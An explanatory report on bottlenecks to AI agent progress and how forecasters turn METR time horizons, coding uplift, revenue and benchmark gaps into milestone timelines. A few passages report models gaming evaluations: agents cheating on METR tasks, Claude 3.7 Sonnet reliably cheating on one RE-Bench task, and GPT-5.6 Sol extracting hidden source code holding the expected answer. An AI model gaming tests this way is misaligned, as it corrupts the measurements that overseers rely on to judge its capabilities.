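# Bottlenecks to near-term progress in AI agents and how forecasters combine them into timelines

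## AI agents, bottlenecks and timeline forecasts

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in a loop. It takes an action with a software tool, receives the result and continues from there, with little supervision, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and the companies that build the models use them in their own research. Forecasters estimate when agents will pass certain milestones, such as when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI help with coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a central date for that milestone, and the dates ranged from late 2027 to early 2030. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and look at much the same evidence.

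Much of the disagreement in this field is about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a limit that slows progress, such as a shortage of chips or a company's reluctance to let software access its accounts.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text or images into more text. Engineers make it into an agent by putting a program around it, called a scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, runs its tests this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a scaffold that gives the model tools and manages the interaction.

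The scaffold first sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs commands. The model writes a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request on a computer and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the model writes another request. The output includes any error messages, so an agent can fix mistakes that would have gone uncorrected in a single reply. In METR's tests, the cycle ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The choice of scaffold affects the result, so METR's staff try the agent on a small set of practice tasks and fix spurious failures before the real test.

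All this takes compute, the processing work of specialised chips. Companies use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models, and chips busy with one of these are not available for the others. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Once the model is finished, every turn of the loop costs money to run. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

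### Where a job can stall

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent first has to reproduce it. If the double charge happens only when two requests arrive within milliseconds of each other, the agent must work out a sequence of events that no single file describes, and the model may lack the ability to do this. The cause may be a lack of relevant training data. For example, the shop's engineers may have built the payment system on their own framework, which isn't on the public web and for which nobody has made practice tasks.

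The agent may instead have a fair chance of success but need many tries. Each try means starting a copy of the shop, reading the logs and paying for the tokens. If twenty tries cost more than an afternoon of an engineer's time, the shop will have the engineer do the work.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the task. An agent that produces a sound repair four times in five is useful for fixing spelling mistakes on a help page. In payment code, the faulty fifth repair loses money, and somebody has to check all five to find it. A METR researcher argued that some tasks, where failure has serious consequences and checking is hard, need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile (METR, 2026).

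The agent might also repair the fault when it would have been wiser to replace the whole ageing payment module. No test settles that question, and the shop may not learn the answer until a year later. Such judgements are hard to train for because nothing scores them quickly. Finally, the agent may lack permission to access live customer records or change the running site, so its repair has to wait for a colleague's approval, however good the model is.

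A bottleneck is binding if loosening it alone would speed progress now. If a shop's agent needs twenty minutes for a repair and approval takes two days, approval is binding in the sense that matters to the owner, because a model twice as fast would save only ten minutes. If the shop then automates approval, those twenty minutes become most of the delay. Two bottlenecks can also cause a delay together without either one binding by itself. If the security and finance teams must both approve the repair, and each takes two days working in parallel, speeding up one team saves no time, even though the two approvals account for nearly all the waiting. Forecasters differ in how they combine many such limits into one date.

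### In the laboratory, on sale, in use

A missing permission keeps people from using a capability that already exists. Forecasts often fail to distinguish between a capability existing and people using it. It helps to separate three events: a company has the capability in its laboratory, the company sells it, and people use it widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly lists the development of a system and its impact on the physical world as separate meanings of "timelines".

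AI developers have usually begun selling new systems soon after building them. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate the delay at 1.2 months, with a plausible range from about a week to six months. How long it then takes for a system to be widely used depends on thousands of buyers, each with its own approval process.

The first event is the hardest for outsiders to see. In October 2026 METR's staff assessed from inside Anthropic how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. Readers therefore have to take the main estimate, which was published, largely on trust. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,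 2026) summarises it as progress at about twice Anthropic's historical rate, and reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

The usual measure of AI agents' capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's version almost identically, for software tasks. METR estimates it from a large set of tasks with known or estimated human completion times.

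The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the material, so an engineer who already knew the code would be quicker. Horizons also vary a great deal with the kind of work. In a follow-up study that METR describes, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

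Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

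Models have been weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. But METR rates newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

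Two days before METR's update, OpenAI, the developer of GPT-6 Astra, published figures from its own offices in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen reports that agents there complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of tasks that involve complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the same OpenAI data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about twelve minutes for real work inside OpenAI. METR's trend rests mostly on self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, while OpenAI's staff assign whatever they need, but this difference may not fully explain such a large gap.

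### Milestones

Forecasts need a defined event, and three recur in this literature. Lifland and Jurkovic defined one of them, the superhuman coder (SC). A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include building an experiment but not choosing which one to build.

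The automated coder (AC) milestone has no multipliers. A leading AI company reaches it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI help with coding. An AC could be much slower and more expensive than an SC, provided the company would still make that choice.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone covers the whole research job, including research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Lifland and colleagues place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast a broader milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

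The AC and SAR tests both compare AI with humans who have no AI. A company's AI could pass either test even if the company would still get more done by keeping its staff and giving them agents. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI forecasting, uses a stricter test that compares AI alone with people who have AI. Under this test, AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. By the post's estimate, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. All of these milestones concern work inside AI labs, so even if an AC arrived in 2028, a bank could not tell from that when its own programming department would shrink.

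### Reading a forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. An 80% interval usually runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance, which leaves one chance in ten on each side. These are the AC forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026:

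| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are nearly the same, but the medians span 26 months and the late dates span forty years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long progress could stall if some limit proves hard to overcome. A headline that quotes only the medians omits this disagreement.

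Because a milestone can come decades late but cannot come before today, these distributions have a long right tail, and the median falls after the most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title for a central estimate. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the scenario's timing had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published.

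Forecast intervals can also be checked against later results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November update reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her range, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

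Most published dates are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. The August forecasts in the table assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. These conditions can matter as much as the model behind the date. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 assuming nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The median moves into 2028 or later even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

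In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz put the chance below 50%, "but not so far under". Their medians fall on opposite sides of the end of 2027, but the disagreement may be quite small.

### The main views

One group of forecasters extends past trends, arguing that scarce chips and data were already slowing progress while those trends formed. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method instead adds up the time needed to close each gap between a benchmark and real engineering work. Other analysts argue that progress can go no faster than companies can obtain compute and useful training data. Others think unreliable results and slow adoption will hold agents back long after benchmarks appear saturated, and Naam's figures lend this view some support.

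These camps disagree most about whether skill at tasks that a program can score carries over to work that needs judgement, and about whether AI that does research can find enough better methods to make up for a shortage of chips.

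## The view that past trends already include the bottlenecks

Forecasters who extrapolate measure what agents can do, work out how fast that measure has grown, and assume it will keep growing at about the same rate, without listing the obstacles ahead. They point out that between 2019 and 2026 developers had to wait for chips, found that pretraining alone did not produce good agents, and had to work out how to apply reinforcement learning and tool use to language models. The time horizon still kept doubling. The measured rate is an average over those years, so it already includes the delays.

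If a courier's past trips averaged 40 kilometres an hour, traffic lights included, anyone who predicts the next trip from that average and then adds ten minutes for traffic lights counts the lights twice. The estimate needs adjusting only if the next trip includes something new, such as a closed bridge. Similarly, a forecaster who starts from METR's trend and adds a year because data are scarce should show that data are scarcer now, relative to what developers need, than they were while the trend formed.

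Progress in 2025 offers some evidence for this view. Companies were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and several were training models with much more compute than GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Extending the old trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes early in the year, gives a little over an hour and a half, which is much closer to GPT-5's result than eight hours even though it ignores the new spending.

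### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, which makes human time a useful measure of difficulty. METR attributes this to agents failing more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step.

METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which suits quantities that differ by multiples. The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. Each task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, METR had no usable timings and relied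 on an expert's estimate.

Next, the agent tries each task six times and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them where necessary. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon multiplied by 2^(−1.39/β). If β were 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about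 10 hours.

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because two numbers fix the whole curve. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, its curve flattens, and METR acknowledges that this can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has got no worse at anything. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) argued that the published 80% figures were wrong by an order of magnitude. This matters to anyone who thinks useful agents must be reliable, since they would want to extrapolate the 80% figures.

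Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance, and fits a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians who reanalysed the data in October 2026, point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore does not build in the exponential growth.

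### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times:

| Period covered | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
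| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure hardly changes because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The table shows faster growth in recent years on either set of tasks, so the acceleration did not come only from the revision. But the new tasks made growth since 2023 look faster than the old ones had, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

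Faisal, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) and the frontier time horizon at about 40 hours. This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier measurements. Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR first published in December 2025, stood at about five hours. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate, and the update came 11 months later. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between. METR had warned since May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the older suite.

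Forecasters still have to choose between the long-run seven-month rate and the recent one. If a trend is trusted because it has absorbed many different obstacles, the long-run rate is the better choice because it covers more of them. The recent rate may owe a lot to companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, which cannot continue indefinitely because reinforcement learning's share of the total cannot exceed 100%. But the oldest data points come from models such as GPT-2 that could barely act as agents, and it is unclear how relevant those points are to models that can work through a week-long task.

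### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know what horizon the milestone requires. Suppose it is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a fiftyfold increase, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That is about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about 40 months at seven.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
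|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 2.6 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 20,000 hours (about ten years) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

The first and last rows correspond to a real disagreement. When Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast of the superhuman coder in April 2025, one put the median required horizon at ten years and the other at 1.5 months. This was partly because they defined the requirement differently. An agent may need a very long horizon on tidy test tasks before it can handle messy real projects, but the required horizon could be much shorter if it is measured on realistic work. Still, the two medians differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. That difference alone would separate their dates by nearly two years at the recent rate and by more than three and a half at the older one.

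By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered this a huge weakness of the method. They doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, because a company could keep its engineers for skills that longer tasks don't test.

Extrapolation is less sensitive to errors in measurement. If every published horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or a year at the recent rate. A comparable error in a slowly growing quantity would shift a forecast by decades.

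### Coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus one and assume that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

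The uplift target is easier to reason about than a horizon because the milestone is about how much work AI does compared with engineers. Uplift also accounts for some lost time that a benchmark leaves out. For example, an hour that an engineer spends checking an agent's faulty repair reduces the uplift.

The present uplift is hard to estimate. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the automated coder is 33 months away if uplift is 1.2 today and 13 months away if it is 4. Small errors matter a lot when uplift is near 1. The excess over 1 is five times as large at 1.2 as at 1.04, a difference of nearly a year's growth.

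The growth rate is based largely on the Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in use by the end, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true excess, the exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate, but it raises the starting level and makes the forecast one doubling time too early. If employees became more enthusiastic as the tools became fashionable, the growth rate is wrong as well.

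METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an experiment instead of self-reports. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is only part of the total uplift, because the comparison is with an older model and not with unaided work. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, and the excess over unaided speed would have grown by nearly two doublings between the models. But this was a pilot with a single task that was easy to score.

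Whether uplift can keep growing like this depends on the work engineers still do themselves. If they must do half the job, they go only twice as fast, even if AI does the other half instantly. For an uplift of 20, their share must fall to 5%. Uplift has grown so far mostly because engineers have handed over the easier half, and the last few percent may include the work that agents are worst at.

### Revenue

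The third quantity that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate is revenue. The reasoning is that customers pay for AI to the extent that it does useful work, so sales roughly measure capability outside the laboratory. Like the other extrapolations, this one needs a current level, a growth rate, and the level at which an automated coder would be likely to exist. If a company has $60 billion in annual revenue that doubles every eight months, it would reach that last level in about 32 months if the level is $1 trillion, or about 19 months if it is $300 billion.

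Revenue fits the extrapolators' argument well because reluctant buyers, slow approvals and poor reliability have all held down past sales. An agent that passes every test still earns little if companies are afraid to connect it to their accounts. Extending the sales trend therefore includes the effects of these bottlenecks.

The target level, however, is little more than a guess. A developer can earn more by selling an existing model to new customers without improving it, and can earn less when rivals force it to cut prices. Revenue may also be misleading just before the milestone, because a company with a very good automated coder might reserve its chips for its own research and sell less to outsiders. Its sales would then flatten as its capability rose.

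Lifland and colleagues were surprised that horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates for the automated coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would provide, because each method only estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder requires. The same model then converts each estimate into a date, so a mistake in that model would shift all three dates together. Each forecaster also gives the methods different weights.

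### Is human time a steady scale?

Extrapolating from 40 hours to 2,000 assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. METR's logistic curve makes the same assumption, since it treats difficulty as linear in the logarithm of human time. Fithian and Nguyen instead estimated the relationship between difficulty and time from the data. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks together with the ability of 26 models.

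The relation between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two sets of estimates were nearly the same, and the authors do not dispute the exponential growth.

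Their warning about the future matters more to forecasters. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the longest tasks then available, which took about 30 hours. If it rises more steeply for projects that last months, each doubling will require more improvement than the last, and the worked example's estimate of 20 months will be too short. If difficulty levels off again, the estimate will be too long. The past trend cannot show which will happen because no model had yet reached tasks that long.

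The human timings are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent rate. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

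METR's trend would understate growth if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Every extrapolation starts from the estimates for the best models, which are also the least certain. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and that modelling choices matter more as models fail fewer of the tasks.

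Cheating adds to the problem. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR's staff detected and treated such runs. One noisy result has little effect on a seven-year trend, but it can easily distort an estimate of whether growth sped up in the last six months.

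### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that people read too much even into the 80% figures. METR concedes much of this. Agents do worse on its messier tasks, and they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Extrapolators reply that if messy work is harder by a constant factor, agents will reach any given task length later, but their time horizon will grow at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, with very different horizons. Witkin responds in Transformer that these comparisons share the flaws of the original measure, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train aggressively for all of them. The agreement between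 these measures therefore adds little evidence, since they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Evidence from Epoch AI, a research group, partly supports Witkin. The group found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Models still trail on METR's own judgement tasks, which also lends Witkin some support.

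Naam finds that, for the same models at 80% success, time horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If the factor stayed constant at 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months at the recent doubling rate. Forecasters would have to adjust for that lag, but the adjustment would be easy.

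Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is the more damaging finding because it suggests a different growth rate. But it covers only a few months, and the benchmark horizons in the comparison were converted from capability scores rather than measured by METR's direct tests of each model. A second year of such data would settle much of the argument. For now, the finding is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the doubling time for work in general.

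### Faster than exponential growth

Some forecasters think a steady doubling time is too cautious. A person who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, while going from two-minute tasks to four-minute tasks may take a new skill. If so, each doubling should be easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours in about 16 months and 20,000 hours in 22, compared with 20 and 32 months at a steady doubling time, and it becomes infinite after 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, the horizon reaches 20,000 hours in four years.

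METR tested the shape of the curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gets a different result by defining the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% reliability horizon over the same period, and the post suggests AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

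The faster growth makes sense because people also fail more often on long tasks, so an agent that beat them at every length would have an infinite horizon on this measure. Anyone who expects AI to overtake people by some date must therefore expect the curve to turn sharply upwards before then. In comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a critic replied that growth would stay exponential until the last few doublings. The post's author defended the hyperbola but played down the predicted date, and said the main lesson was not to treat horizons at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress towards human level.

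Forecasters can't choose between these positions from the measurements alone. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data, and they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The data support rapid growth up to now, but anyone who extends the trend several more doublings has to choose the curve on other grounds.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and questions whether the curve's shape means anything. Lewis argues that calling progress exponential or slowing requires a scale on which every step is an equal gain in ability, as each degree is an equal gain in heat, and that no such scale exists for AI. Fithian and Nguyen's ability score, for example, rises roughly in a straight line over the same period in which the horizon doubles repeatedly, though both describe the same test results. Forecasters can still work without such a scale, because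 they only need to know where the milestone lies on the scale they chose and when the line will reach it. But a steep-looking curve is not by itself evidence that the milestone is close.

The shape of the trend matters less when only a few doublings remain, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues give for preferring uplift. With Kokotajlo's inputs, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last brings the automated coder forward by three months, from 21 months away to 18. If the required horizon is ten years, the same change brings it forward by ten months.

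## The view that each remaining gap must be crossed and counted

In the April 2025 forecast, Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough for a superhuman coder, but set the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks to allow for the difference between those tasks and real work. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, this twentyfold allowance adds about 19 months to the forecast. Forecasters cannot check the size of the allowance from the trend itself.

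Some forecasters prefer to break such an allowance into parts. They name each difference between a benchmark and a job, estimate how long agents will take to overcome it, and add up the estimates. They argue that benchmark designers need tasks a program can score, and so choose work with clear instructions, little existing code and a test at the end. Work on the online shop's payment system has none of these features. Rising scores therefore show that agents are getting better at benchmark-style tasks, but are only weak evidence about messier work.

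The fullest example is "benchmarks and gaps", the second method in the April 2025 forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic developed the method with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Lifland gave it significantly more weight than the horizon trend because it models the gaps explicitly, rather than leaving them implicit in the required horizon.

### RE-Bench as the starting point

The method begins with a forecast of when agents will saturate RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR. One task is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, and another is to optimise a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a chip. Each task has a continuous score, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for a human expert's reference solution. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in April 2025,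 scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one.

Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at a score of 1.5, which they estimated would beat about 95% of human attempts and roughly match what the best human would average across the tasks. The agent also had to cost no more than a person doing the same work. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck if they tried often enough and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

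They then fitted a logistic curve to the best scores so far, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. The fit gave a saturation date in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by around half a year. Their own forecasts were less definite. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used one from September 2025 to January 2031.

They pictured an agent at this level needing substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it could sometimes work for hours with very little. None of them expected it to replace engineers.

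### The seven gaps

The forecasters next defined a series of milestones. Each one keeps the requirements of the previous milestone and adds a difficulty, so an agent cannot reach them out of order. The forecasters then estimated how many months of AI progress, at the 2024 pace, separate each milestone from the next. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the agent must now do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
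|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work without supplied feedback | Do this with no tests and only a vague description | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
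| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 74.6 |

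The sums illustrate the method and are not the simulation's output. The simulation draws each gap from a skewed distribution, and the medians of such distributions generally do not add up to the median of the total. It also correlates the draws, on the reasoning that if one gap proves hard to cross, the others probably will too.

For the time-horizon row, the forecasters had a trend to use. Lifland guessed that an agent at saturation would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The milestone required a horizon of roughly 90 hours, the middle of Lifland's range. Getting there takes about five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The simulation, which draws from the full ranges, gave 18 months.

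Faster growth in the horizon shortens only that row. If agents had mastered month-long projects on the day they saturated RE-Bench, Lifland would still count 24.5 months of progress before a superhuman coder, and FutureSearch would count 61.9. A forecaster who accepts the list of gaps therefore cannot treat a long horizon as proof that a superhuman coder is near, because the tasks used to measure the horizon come with instructions and tests.

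### From months of progress to a date

AI progress was unlikely to stay at its 2024 pace, since agents would be helping with the research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of progress in 2024 came from more compute and half from better algorithms, and that AI would speed up only the algorithms. If a is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to 2024, overall progress runs at (1 + a)/2 times the 2024 pace. In Lifland's central estimates, a is about 1.17 when agents saturate RE-Bench and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. In between it grows exponentially with the fraction x of the total gap that agents have crossed:

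a(x) = 1.17 × (8.5 / 1.17)ˣ

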